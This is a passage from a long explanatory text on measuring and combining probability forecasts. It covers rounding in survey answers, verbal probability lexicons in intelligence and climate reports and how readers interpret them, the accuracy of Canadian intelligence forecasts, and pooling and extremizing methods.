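Many other multiples of ten also failed Gouret's test. This may explain why 50 did not stand out in the dementia survey, since many of the other answers were vague too. Researchers can also ask respondents about each answer separately. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, had 1,020 people estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and then say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances.

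### Frequencies that cannot count against calibration

The HRS interviews the same people repeatedly, so researchers can eventually compare many of the answers with what happened. Suppose everyone who answers 30 has rounded to the nearest ten, and that their beliefs are calibrated, so the event happens for 27% of the people who believe 27%, and likewise for other beliefs. The frequency among everyone who answered 30 then equals their average belief, which can be anywhere from 25% to 35%. A frequency in this range is therefore not evidence against calibrated beliefs.

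In general, if people who answer v have beliefs within h of v, and the event happens to a share f of them, their average belief is wrong by at least

|f − v| − h

or by nothing, if this is negative. When the event follows 42% of the answers of 30, the average belief is at least 7 points too low. It could be up to 17 points too low, if everyone's belief was close to 25%.

A small sample adds chance error to the uncertainty from rounding. Suppose 400 people answer 30 and the event happens to 38% of them. If their answers are taken at face value, this looks like clear miscalibration, because 38% is 3.5 standard errors above 30%. But it is only 1.3 standard errors above 35%, the top of the range that rounds to 30, and chance could easily explain that gap. With 4,000 people, 38% would be strong evidence that beliefs were too low. A frequency of 34% would not be strong evidence of this at any sample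 size, because it lies within the rounding range.

This tests what people believe. If events given a 30% chance happen 35% of the time, the reports are off by five points, and a reader who takes them literally will be misled even if people's beliefs are perfect. A researcher who wants to use the answers as forecasts should therefore still measure the calibration of the answers at face value.

At the ends of the scale, the interval of beliefs that round to an answer extends in only one direction. Someone who rounds to tens says 0 for any belief up to 5%. Events given a 0 by such respondents can therefore happen up to 5% of the time even if the respondents are calibrated, whereas if the 0 is taken literally, a single occurrence proves it wrong.

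The ranges that people give for themselves can be much wider. In the dementia survey, the ranges people gave ran from 16% to 46% on average. Medical studies put the lifetime risk at about 14% to 37%, depending on the study and on people's age and sex. Nearly all of these estimates fall within the respondents' average range, so they can't show whether this group is too worried about dementia or not worried enough.

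### Fine and coarse rounders in one group

People who give the same answer may have rounded it by different amounts. If 60% of those who say 30 round to tens and 40% round to fives, the average belief can be up to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 4 points from 30, so the compatible range is 26% to 34%. (This assumes that the beliefs of each group are calibrated separately.)

The effect on the calibration curve is larger when some people round very coarsely. Suppose everyone's beliefs are calibrated and spread evenly from 0% to 40%. Half the respondents round to the nearest ten, and the other half round to the nearest of 0, 50 and 100. The table shows how often the event happens after each answer.

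| Answer | People who round to tens | People who use only 0, 50 and 100 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 10% | – | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | – | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | – | 30% |
| 40% | 37.5% | – | 37.5% |
| 50% | – | 32.5% | 32.5% |

In the combined group, the event is more common after an answer of 0 than after 10, and less common after 50 than after 40. An analyst might conclude that respondents who say 0 are overconfident and those who say 50 are confused. The monotonic sweep, which assumes that the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises, would also be unreliable here.

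Both groups have the same beliefs, but the ECE of the reports is 0.6 percentage points for the people who round to tens and 14.4 points for the others. People with less education tend to round more coarsely, so a researcher who compares calibration between educational groups may mostly be measuring differences in rounding.

An analyst can infer each person's rounding habit from their answers to other questions, then plot those who use tens separately from those who only use 0, 50 and 100. An answer of 0 stands for 0% to 5% in the first group and 0% to 25% in the second. The other answers provide information that a record of this one question and its outcomes doesn't contain.

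### Intervals or a model of rounding

Treating answers as intervals is safer than taking them at face value, but it can leave very little to test. If any answer of 50 could mean anything from 0 to 100, the 50s alone would make the average belief about living to 75 uncertain by 11 points in either direction. Narrower intervals are more informative, but Gouret's results suggest that five points either side is too narrow for many answers that are multiples of ten.

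Kleinjans and van Soest (2014) instead built a statistical model of how people answer six of the HRS questions. It separates respondents' underlying beliefs from rounding, from a tendency to say 0, 50 or 100, and from refusals to answer. By making assumptions about how beliefs are distributed, such a model can give a single estimate, whereas intervals give a range. According to Gouret, it also limits rounding to five points in either direction when the answer is a multiple of ten, so it doesn't avoid that problem.

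A model of the beliefs behind rounded answers seems worth using, despite its assumptions, to estimate a population's average belief, but it is harder to trust for testing calibration. Suppose the event happens in 34% of the cases where people answer 30%. If the model puts their average belief at 30%, they were wrong by four points, and if it puts the average at 34%, they were right. The answers and outcomes fit both possibilities, so the conclusion depends on the distribution of beliefs the model assumes. An analyst could reasonably start with the intervals and treat any miscalibration that only the model finds as tentative.

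Better questions would reduce the need for either method. Manski and Molinari recommended in 2010 that interviewers ask people how much they had rounded and why. Question order may matter too. In the dementia survey, 78 people answered the first dementia question with a range, perhaps because an earlier question about long-term care had introduced that option. When interviewers then asked them for a single number, over 90% chose one inside their range.

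## Intelligence analysts' probability words and the numbers readers give them

Intelligence analysts usually write a word such as "likely" instead of a number, and each reader has to decide what number it stands for. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

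Nobody could have tested whether the phrase "serious possibility" was calibrated. An analyst could count how often events described that way happened, but the writers had no common number to compare the count with. A lexicon is supposed to solve this problem by assigning a range of probabilities to each approved term.

### From Kent's odds table to Directive 203

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first tried to attach odds to eleven phrases. They gave up because the evidence seldom justified such fine distinctions, and words could not have conveyed them to readers anyway. Their next table started from the numbers and had five levels:

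- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

They reserved "possible" for important events that nobody could assign odds to, and they banned modifiers, so analysts could no longer write "serious possibility". The table has gaps. It has no phrase for a probability of 15%, for example, because "almost certainly not" stops at 12% and "probably not" starts at 20%.

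Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964) reported what 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers thought such phrases meant. Ninety percent of the analysts gave "probably" a number within 10 points of the most common answer, 75%. Only 49% came that close to the most common answer for "serious possibility". Policy officers often chose lower numbers than analysts, such as 80% instead of 90% for "highly likely". But their most common answer for "serious possibility" was 70%, compared with 60% among analysts, the reverse of what Kent had experienced.

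The current US lexicon is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The table compares this lexicon with that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, as quoted in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019).

| Directive 203 terms | Directive 203 range | Climate panel's range for the same or nearest term |
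|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | below 1% ("exceptionally unlikely") |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | below 10% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | below 33% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | – |
| likely, probable | 55–80% | above 66% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | above 90% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | above 99% ("virtually certain") |

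The directive's ranges meet at their edges, so an analyst can call an 80% chance either "likely" or "very likely". The climate panel's ranges are nested, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues point out that readers may wonder whether "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins. The panel intends it to go up to 100%.

ODNI also separates likelihood from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. Analysts must not put a phrase like "high confidence" in the same sentence as a likelihood term. Otherwise, a reader of "we have high confidence that a coup is unlikely" might struggle to tell which phrase gives the chance of a coup.

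### Ways of turning a word into a number

Researchers can ask people for their best numerical estimate of what "likely" means. The average shows what number a typical reader would use, and the spread shows how much readers disagree.

Researchers can also ask each reader for the lowest and highest probability the word could mean. These bounds measure how vague the word is to that reader, not how much readers disagree. If one reader says 60–65% and another says 85–90%, the word is precise to both, but they would still misunderstand each other.

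A membership function describes how well each number fits the word, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wintle and colleagues built one for each person by drawing a triangle that rises from the lowest estimate to the best estimate and falls to the highest. For someone who answers 55%, 70% and 85%, membership is 1 at 70%, 0.5 at 62.5% and 0 at 50%. A membership of 0.5 means that the word half fits the number, and is not a probability. They averaged the triangles over all participants and put the boundary between neighbouring terms at the number that fitted both equally well. In the original version of the method, people directly rate how well various terms describe a given number.

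The peak-value method uses only the best estimates. It puts the boundary between two terms at the probability that equally many people gave for each term.

Best estimates help predict how a reader will interpret a word, and the boundaries help a writer choose a word for a number. Wintle and colleagues applied both boundary methods to answers from 809 people who saw the directive's seven terms without context. The resulting ranges were fairly close to the official ones, but people read "almost no chance" and "almost certainly" as less extreme than the directive defines them, and "unlikely" and "likely" as more extreme. Membership functions gave narrower ranges than peak values did at the two ends of the scale.

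### Four ways of showing the lexicon to readers

In their main experiment, Wintle and colleagues showed 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Each of the phrases "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" appeared in two of the sentences. After each sentence, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability its author meant.

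One randomly assigned group had no guide to the terms. A second could click a link to the directive's table, and a third could see a term's range by hovering the mouse over it. The fourth saw the range in brackets beside the term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

The measure of agreement was the width shared by the participant's range and the official one, divided by the total width the two ranges cover. For example, if a participant gives 1–15% for "very unlikely" and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 percentage points and together cover 19, so the agreement is 53%.

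| Format | Average overlap with the lexicon | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range shown under the mouse | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the mouse-over text helped little, partly because over half of the people who had them never used them. Those who clicked the link did so for an average of only two of the eight sentences. Even among people who used these guides at least once, overlap was only 44% with the link and 49% with the mouse-over text.

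An overlap of 66% seems low for people who could have copied the range from the screen, but the measure marks down anyone who gives a narrower range than the official one. An answer of 60–75% for "likely" lies entirely within 55–80% but scores only 60%. The share of best estimates inside the official range avoids this problem, and nearly one in five best estimates still fell outside the range printed beside the word.

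Disagreement between readers can cost more accuracy than the width of the lexicon's categories. Over all four groups, best estimates for "likely" averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Suppose that events described as "likely" happen 67.5% of the time, the midpoint of the official range. Readers who use their own numbers then add an average of

(0.73 − 0.675)² + 0.13² ≈ 0.020

to the expected Brier score. The width of the category adds only about 0.005, if analysts' probabilities are spread evenly over it. For "unlikely", readers' estimates had a standard deviation of 21 points, and the same calculation gives 0.044. The small loss from rounding geopolitical forecasts to this lexicon therefore applies only if readers know the lexicon and use its midpoints.

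Budescu and colleagues had earlier run similar experiments with sentences from climate-panel reports. According to Wintle and colleagues, only 21% of best estimates in one of these studies fell inside the panel's ranges when readers had no guide, and 30% did when the ranges were given in brackets. On average, readers took "unlikely" to mean 44% and "likely" to mean 54%, a difference of ten points, although the panel's ranges for the two words are 33 points apart.

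The panel's notation may be part of the reason. In another experiment, readers' numbers were less bunched around the middle when the text gave both ends of the range, such as "66–100%", than when it gave only ">66%". Readers' interpretations also correlated with their beliefs about climate change, an effect that a lexicon can't easily remove.

### Pooled results from other studies

Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, combined 21 articles published between 1967 and 2018. They computed an average meaning for 35 expressions, from 7% for "impossible" through 50% for "perhaps" to 95% for "definite". (An average for "impossible" can be zero only if everyone answers zero, so a few odd answers are enough to raise it.)

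They call the result a consensus across studies, which seems overstated because, for 29 of the 35 expressions, the differences between studies were too large to be due to chance. The studies covered several languages and groups as different as nurses, auditors and students, so a pooled average may not describe any particular group of readers well.

People seem to agree more on the order of the expressions than on the numbers they stand for. Vogel and colleagues cite a comparison in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 expressions similarly but gave them quite different numbers. Disagreement about numbers is less harmful than disagreement about order, because it can be corrected with a record of outcomes.

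In health care, Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (2021), reviewed 33 studies of laypeople, which covered 145 terms. "Likely" meant 72% on average, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 66% to 94%. Individual participants put "rare" anywhere from 0% to 80% and "common" anywhere from 10% to 100%. Some people's "rare" was therefore more probable than other people's "common". (Researchers have also asked language models to put numbers on such words.)

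The official meaning of a probability word can be far from its ordinary meaning, as the European Commission's lexicon for drug labels shows. The lexicon defines a "rare" side effect as one that affects 0.01% to 0.1% of patients, but lay readers on average took the word to mean 10%, at least a hundred times too high. "Common" officially means 1% to 10%, and readers on average took it to mean 59%. In two studies with 1,053 participants in total, about 70% of readings fell outside the official ranges. A manufacturer with perfect data on side effects could therefore follow the lexicon exactly and still misinform most patients.

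### Context, base rates and severity

People also read the same word differently depending on the event it describes. Someone who hears that snow is "likely" tomorrow may well take it to mean a higher number in January than in May, because they combine the word with what they know about how often it snows. Training does not necessarily prevent this. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters who had learned to associate particular numbers with particular phrases. The forecasters' readings still varied with context as much as other people's.

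In the averages that Andreadis and colleagues report, people read the same word as a slightly lower probability when the side effect was severe. They took "rare" to mean 14% for mild side effects and 10% for severe ones, and "common" to mean 50% and 43%. One might expect frightening outcomes to raise the estimates instead, but readers may be adjusting for base rates, since severe side effects are usually less frequent than mild ones. The evidence is thin, because each average comes from three studies and the margins of error for "rare" are wide.

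Wark found that context had little effect. When phrases appeared in sentences from intelligence documents, the most common readings stayed within 10 points of those for the phrases alone. But each phrase was typically tested in only one sentence, and Wark could not tell whether respondents' knowledge of the subject influenced their answers.

If writers also adjust their words to the base rate, a calibration check can miss readers' errors. Suppose analysts write "likely" for an incumbent's re-election when they think the chance is 80%, and for a coup when they think it is 55%. If both probabilities are accurate and the analysts make equally many forecasts of each kind, 67.5% of the events they call "likely" happen, which matches the midpoint of the directive's range. But a reader who uses that midpoint is 12.5 points too low on every election and 12.5 points too high on every coup, and these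 errors cancel as they do inside an evaluation bin.

### When 70 of 100 "likely" claims come true

Suppose an analyst checks 100 claims rated "likely" in a set of reports and finds that 70 were true. To measure calibration, the analyst has to choose a number for "likely", and the result depends heavily on that number.

| Number used for "likely" | Value | Gap from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer of analysts in the 1964 survey | 70% | 0 points |
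| Average in the health studies | 71.9% | 1.9 |
| Midpoint of Directive 203 range (55–80%) | 67.5% | 2.5 |
| Average of readers of US intelligence sentences | 73% | 3 |
| Kent's odds table | 75% | 5 |
| Midpoint of climate panel's range (66–100%) | 83% | 13 |
| Average of readers of climate-panel sentences | 54% | 16 |

With 100 claims, the standard error is about 4.6 points, so chance could easily explain the 2.5-point gap but hardly the 13-point one. The same record looks well calibrated under the intelligence lexicon and clearly overconfident under the climate panel's. If readers take "likely" to mean 54%, the reports will have led them to underestimate how probable these events were.

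Using the midpoint is questionable because both lexicons allow authors to write "likely" for any probability in the word's range. As with rounded survey answers, a frequency inside the range is not evidence that the authors' beliefs were miscalibrated, and 70% is inside both ranges. A frequency of 60% would be inside the intelligence directive's range but 6 points below the climate panel's, while 90% would be inside the panel's range but 10 points above the directive's.

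Anyone who publishes an ECE for probability words should therefore state which numbers they assigned to the words, and preferably show the result for more than one table of word-to-number translations. Resolution does not depend on this choice, because an analyst can compute it without translating the words into numbers.

### Canadian forecasts with numbers in the drafts

A more direct way to check analysts' calibration is to have them record a number when they choose the word. A Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa did this for years. In internal drafts, its analysts put one of nine values, from 0/10 to 10/10, beside each forecast, and they left the numbers out of the finished reports. In one draft, "almost certain" stood for 9/10.

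*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) analysed the unit's drafts from March 2005 to December 2011, which contained 2,315 unconditional forecasts. About 16% had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might" that the unit considered too vague to translate into one. Experts from outside the unit then judged whether the predicted events had happened. For about a fifth of the numbered forecasts, the outcome was ambiguous, usually because the forecast was imprecise. After these and a few other exclusions, 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts remained.

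Their average Brier score was 0.074, which divides into calibration error, resolution and uncertainty as follows:

0.074 = 0.016 − 0.182 + 0.240

The resolution is high, at 76% of the largest value possible for these events. The calibration error of 0.016 corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of 12.7 percentage points, and most of it came from underconfidence. Events the analysts considered probable happened more often than they had said, and events they considered improbable happened less often.

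Mandel and Barnes corrected this by multiplying the log-odds of every forecast by 2.2 and rounding the result to the nearest value on the unit's scale. A forecast of 75% became 90%, and 25% became 10%. The gap fell to 4.6 points. They tested the correction on the same forecasts they fitted it to, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. It also turned 90% into 100%, which improves the Brier score if nearly all of those events happen. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty would be infinite if even one of them did not happen.

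The missing forecasts could have made the unit look better than it was. When Mandel and Barnes counted each "could" or "might" as 50%, the Brier score rose to 0.097, which is still good. But no one can tell whether "might" was calibrated, and analysts can always use it to avoid a bad score.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubt that the questions were hard. Almost all the forecasts (96%) concerned events less than a year away, and more than half had a Brier score of 0.01 or less, meaning that the analyst was nearly certain and right. Experts rated 55% of the questions as "harder", but only afterwards, when hindsight could have affected their ratings. The best teams in Tetlock and Mellers's forecasting tournament achieved similar Brier scores over similar periods. The Canadian results are therefore good evidence that one unit could judge short-range questions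 well, but only weak evidence about intelligence analysts in general. Little other evidence is available because, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy.

The study measured the calibration of the numbers in the drafts, but the unit's clients saw only the words. A client who took "almost certain" to mean 97%, the midpoint of the US range, would have been more certain than the analysts intended. Because the analysts were underconfident, this misreading would probably have brought the client closer to the truth. A client who read every term as closer to 50%, as readers of the climate-panel sentences did, would have made the underconfidence worse.

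### The case for words

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) say that vague statements of probability are common and deliberate in national security. One reason is that people find words more natural than numbers and can use them to express uncertainty about the judgement itself (Dhami, 2018, *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*). Canadian analysts were reluctant to give numbers partly because they did not see how to calculate them for the kinds of events they assessed.

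An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief calls the directive's scale restrictive and cumbersome. It argues that the best intelligence work is often a quick email or phone call, and describes past debates over "likely" and "very likely" when the customer only needed to know that something was likely. This is a fair point about some customers, but one who will act only if the chance is above 70% cannot tell from "likely" whether to act.

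How easy people find numerical probabilities may also depend largely on habit. According to Wintle and colleagues, Barnes, who introduced the numbers in the Canadian unit, reported that analysts resisted them at first but became used to them. Barnes also reported that the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgements.

A more serious argument is that numbers make the analysis look more rigorous than it is. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in some of its reports in 1976, after its leaders had wondered why analysts could not do what weather forecasters did. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that the agency surveyed 750 readers, and that most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages and said they increased their confidence in the information. This could count against percentages if they make readers more confident without making the judgements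 more accurate, as several analysts in the trial warned.

The agency nevertheless extended the practice that July and kept it up until at least August 1977. Marchio thinks it ended mainly because the officials who had pushed for it left, though many readers had also never cared much about it. In a 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence, people seemed satisfied with "probably" and "likely", though they admitted the words did not mean the same thing to everyone.

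Patients tend to want numbers. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most people preferred numbers, either alone or with words. Ministers and generals may differ, but they too have to weigh a risk against the downsides of acting. When they are given only a word, they still supply their own numbers, and those numbers differ from person to person, as they did among the members of Kent's board.

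Putting the official range in brackets greatly reduces this disagreement, but a reader could easily mistake "likely (55–80%)" for the analyst's own margin of error. An analyst who believes 78% could write "likely (about 78%)", which is just as short. If false precision is a concern, the analyst can also state how resilient the number is, as Lewis proposes.

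## Combining forecasts that are rounded or given in words

A minister who reads two intelligence reports that both call a coup "likely" has to combine them into one judgement. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, ran eight studies with 7,334 participants on how people do this. People tended to average the forecasts when advisers gave numbers, but were more likely to end up surer than either adviser when the advisers used words that agreed.

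In a study described in Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*, participants read the opinions of two fictional financial advisers and then forecast whether a stock would be worth more in a year. When both advisers called a rise "rather likely", the seventh of ten steps on the scale that participants used for their own answer, more than 29% of participants chose step 8, 9 or 10. When the advisers gave numbers instead, a little over 10% did. The difference also appeared when participants forecast baseball games and when they bet money on a football game. *How to Combine Experts' Predictions* (Dinerstein, 2019) reports that the difference grew with the number of advisers, up to about five.

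In the stock study, about 70% of the people who read two identical phrases gave a forecast no higher than the advisers', so the paper's subtitle, "likely and likely is very likely", was true of only a minority.

In *Combining verbal forecasts*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) repeated the stock study with 597 people and added two phrases. Participants rated the chance of a rise on a scale from 1 to 10 after one forecast, and again after a second, identical one.

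| Both advisers say | Average meaning of the phrase | Change in rating after the second forecast |
|---|---|---|
| rather likely | 68% | +1.01 |
| a chance | 42% | +0.86 |
| 60–70% | – | +0.50 |
| 30–40% | – | +0.55 |
| not completely certain | 52% | −0.52 |
| rather unlikely | 27% | −0.66 |

The direction of the change depended more on the wording than on the probability. "A chance" draws attention to the event happening, so hearing it twice raised the ratings, even though people took it to mean less than 50%. People took "not completely certain" to mean a higher probability, but hearing it twice lowered the ratings. No sensible rule for combining probabilities would produce both results. Numerical forecasts also had some effect here, unlike in the original study, so people do not always just average them.

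### Shared and separate evidence

When two advisers each forecast 70%, the right combined forecast depends on whether they used the same evidence. If both read the same report and drew the same conclusion, the second forecast adds no information, and the combined forecast should be 70%. If they used separate evidence, and the event had a 50% chance before either saw any, each adviser's evidence favours the event by 7 to 3. Multiplying these odds gives 49 to 9, or about 84%.

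Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, tested whether people distinguish between forecasts based on separate evidence and forecasts based on shared evidence. Their 241 participants estimated the chances of tennis doubles teams whose players had been paired at random. Two scouts gave identical forecasts. In half of the trials each scout had watched a different player, and in the other half both had watched both players. The second forecast moved estimates towards the nearer end of a nine-point scale by an average of 0.38 points when the evidence was separate and 0.22 when it was shared. Whether the forecasts were given in words or numbers mattered more, with average shifts of 0.45 points for words and 0.15 for numbers. The effect of separate rather than shared evidence was about the same in both formats. A second study, with 238 people and scouts who disagreed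 slightly, gave similar averages.

If the nine points are evenly spaced from 0% to 100%, participants moved by about 5 percentage points when the evidence was separate, but should have moved by about 14. When the evidence was shared, they moved by nearly 3 percentage points, but should not have moved at all. The tennis story made the source of the evidence unusually obvious. Dinerstein writes that in one of Mislavsky and Gaertig's studies, telling participants that the advisers had different sources made no difference.

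When two agencies each judge an event "likely", the combined judgement can be "very likely". The US intelligence directive defines "likely" as 55% to 80%. Two independent judgements at the midpoint, 67.5%, combine to 81%, just inside the range for "very likely". But the agencies could have meant any probabilities in the range for "likely", so the correct combined probability could be anywhere from 60% to 94%. If both agencies relied on the same informant, the combined judgement is still only "likely".

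### Averaging rounded numbers

The simplest way to combine numerical forecasts is a linear pool, which is a plain or weighted average of the probabilities. Averaging removes rounding errors only if they differ from person to person. If everyone believes 33% and rounds to the nearest ten, the average will be 30%, however many people are included.

If the forecasters' beliefs differ, some forecasters round up. The table shows the average report in a large group whose beliefs average 33% and follow a bell curve.

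| Standard deviation of beliefs | Average report | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 30.0% | −3.0 |
| 1 point | 30.2% | −2.8 |
| 2.5 points | 32.1% | −0.9 |
| 5 points | 33.0% | 0.0 |

The error nearly disappears once the standard deviation of the beliefs reaches half the rounding step, when most beliefs fall within a range about two steps wide. In a small group, some chance error remains. Rounding to tens gives each report an error with a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, so the average of ten reports is typically off by 0.9 points.

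Rounding errors don't cancel out near the ends of the scale, because people can't round past 0% or 100%. If everyone's belief is between 1% and 4% and they round to the nearest 10%, the average report is 0%, even if one person thinks the event is four times as likely as another does. Averaging also doesn't remove the error from people who answer 50% because they have no idea, since they all move the average toward 50%.

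Rounding distorts the median more than the mean, because the median of an odd number of rounded reports is always one of the values on the scale. In the last row of the table, about two thirds of the group believe the probability is below 35% and report 30% or lower, so the median report is 30%.

### Multiplying odds

When forecasters have independent evidence, the correct rule is to multiply:

combined odds = prior odds × Πᵢ (oddsᵢ / prior odds)

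Here oddsᵢ is p/(1 − p) for forecaster i, and the prior odds are the odds everyone started from. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so if the prior odds are even, the combined log-odds are the sum of the forecasters' log-odds.

Rounding errors compound when independent forecasts are combined. A forecast of 0.64 has odds of 1.78, and multiplying the odds of five such independent forecasts gives 17.8, or a probability of 0.947. If all five forecasters round to 0.60, the odds are 1.5 each and 7.6 combined, or a probability of 0.884. Rounding each forecast by four percentage points therefore more than doubles the combined probability that the event will not happen, from 5.3% to 11.6%.

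These five errors all had the same sign. If the forecasts differ enough for the errors to be independent, the total error in log-odds grows with the square root of the number of forecasters instead of the number itself. For five forecasts fairly close to 50%, the total is then typically about 0.26, compared with 0.85 in the example, which would turn 0.947 into 0.932 or 0.958. So even when the errors are independent, multiplying accumulates rounding errors that averaging would shrink.

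### Zeros and ones

The log-odds pool is between these two rules. It averages the forecasters' log-odds and converts the result back into a probability, which gives more weight to forecasts near 0 and 1 than a linear pool does. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put the probability of an event at 10% and 1%. The log-odds pool gives 3.2% and the linear pool 5.5%. The essay favors 5.5% for someone who trusts the experts but doesn't know which of them to believe. This choice is sound if exactly one of them has the right number, but less so if each knows something the other doesn't.

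The choice between pools matters more when forecasts are rounded. If the second expert rounds 1% to 0%, the linear pool falls from 5.5% to 5%. The log-odds pool falls to 0%, because the logarithm of zero odds is minus infinity, which the other forecasts can't outweigh. If one forecaster says 0% and another says 100%, the log-odds pool is undefined.

Such reports are common. In the geopolitical tournaments, 19% of forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. If these had been scattered at random, 88% of pools of ten would have contained at least one. (They probably cluster on easy questions, so the real share would be lower.)

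The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces 0 with a small positive number and 1 with a number slightly below 1. The result depends on the numbers the analyst picks. In the next table, nine forecasters say 30%, and the tenth believes 4% but says 0%.

| Value used in place of 0% | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|
| none | 0% |
| 0.01% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 19% |
| 1% | 23% |
| 2.5% | 24% |
| 4% (the true belief) | 25% |

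A reported 0% is better replaced with the average belief of people who give that answer than with 0.01%. Analysts may choose 0.01% because it seems to change the data least, but it turns a mild rounding error into a claim of near certainty. If a forecaster rounds to the nearest 10%, an answer of 0% covers beliefs up to 5%, so 2.5% is a reasonable replacement. For a forecaster who uses whole percentages, it would be about 0.25%. The forecaster's other answers help show how they round. The choice of replacement matters even more when the analyst multiplies odds, because the replacement then counts in full, whereas in an average of ten forecasts it has only one tenth of the weight.

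### Making the average more extreme

Real forecasters usually share some of their evidence but not all of it. Averaging then gives a forecast that is too cautious, and multiplying the odds gives one that is too bold. A common compromise is extremizing, which pushes an average away from 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

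t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This multiplies the log-odds of p by a, as Mandel and Barnes did to correct the Canadian analysts' underconfidence. In a log-odds pool of n forecasters, setting a = 1 leaves the pooled forecast unchanged, and setting a = n gives the same result as starting from even odds and multiplying by each forecaster's odds.

Baron and colleagues give two reasons for an a above 1. The first is noise near the ends of the scale. If the right forecast is 99%, a forecaster can err upwards by at most one point but downwards by many, which makes the mean too low but doesn't affect the median. The second reason, which affects both, is that forecasters know they lack some of the available information, so they sensibly keep their forecasts closer to 50%. The group as a whole has more of that information than any one member, so its combined forecast can be closer to 0% or 100%.

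Baron and colleagues tested this on about 80 yes-or-no questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project. For the mean forecast of people who rated themselves as relatively expert on a question, the best a was 2.43, which turns 70% into 89%. It lowered the Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148. For the less expert half, the best a was 3.08, and the score fell from 0.196 to 0.139. The best values for the median forecast were lower, at 1.78 and 2.34, as expected from the first reason. They chose a on the same questions they scored, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones.

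*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) introduces a similar one-parameter method that works in log-odds from the start. It outperformed several widely used ways of combining forecasts when tested on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated

Averaged forecasts need extremizing even when each forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated.

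Two forecasters predict an event with a base rate of 50%, each using a separate clue that is right 80% of the time. Each says 80% or 20% and is calibrated. When both say 80%, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so the event happens 94% of the time, but the average of their forecasts is only 80%. When they disagree, the average is 50%, which is correct. Each forecaster has an ECE of zero, but their average has an ECE of 0.096. Extremizing the average with a = 2 removes this error.

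The general argument is short. For a calibrated forecaster, the average of y × p over all cases equals the average of p², because the outcomes y among cases with forecast p average p. Let m be the weighted average of several calibrated forecasts, with weights wᵢ. Then

average of (y × m) = Σᵢ wᵢ × average of pᵢ² ≥ average of m²

The inequality is Jensen's, as in the argument about binned errors, and the two sides are equal only if the forecasters always agree. If m were calibrated, the two sides would be equal. When the forecasters sometimes disagree, the left side is larger, so outcomes rise more steeply than m does, and the average is underconfident. The same is true of coarse reports, because a forecaster who uses only three values, each correctly labelled, is still calibrated. Averaging several such forecasters therefore also gives an underconfident result if they sometimes disagree.

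Pushing the average forecast away from 50% is right only if every forecaster started at 50%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that the push should be away from the prior probability. If an event has a base rate of 20%, an average forecast of 40% means the forecasters have found evidence in its favour. Pushing that forecast away from 50% with a = 1.73 lowers it to 33%, but pushing it away from 20% by the same factor raises it to 58%.

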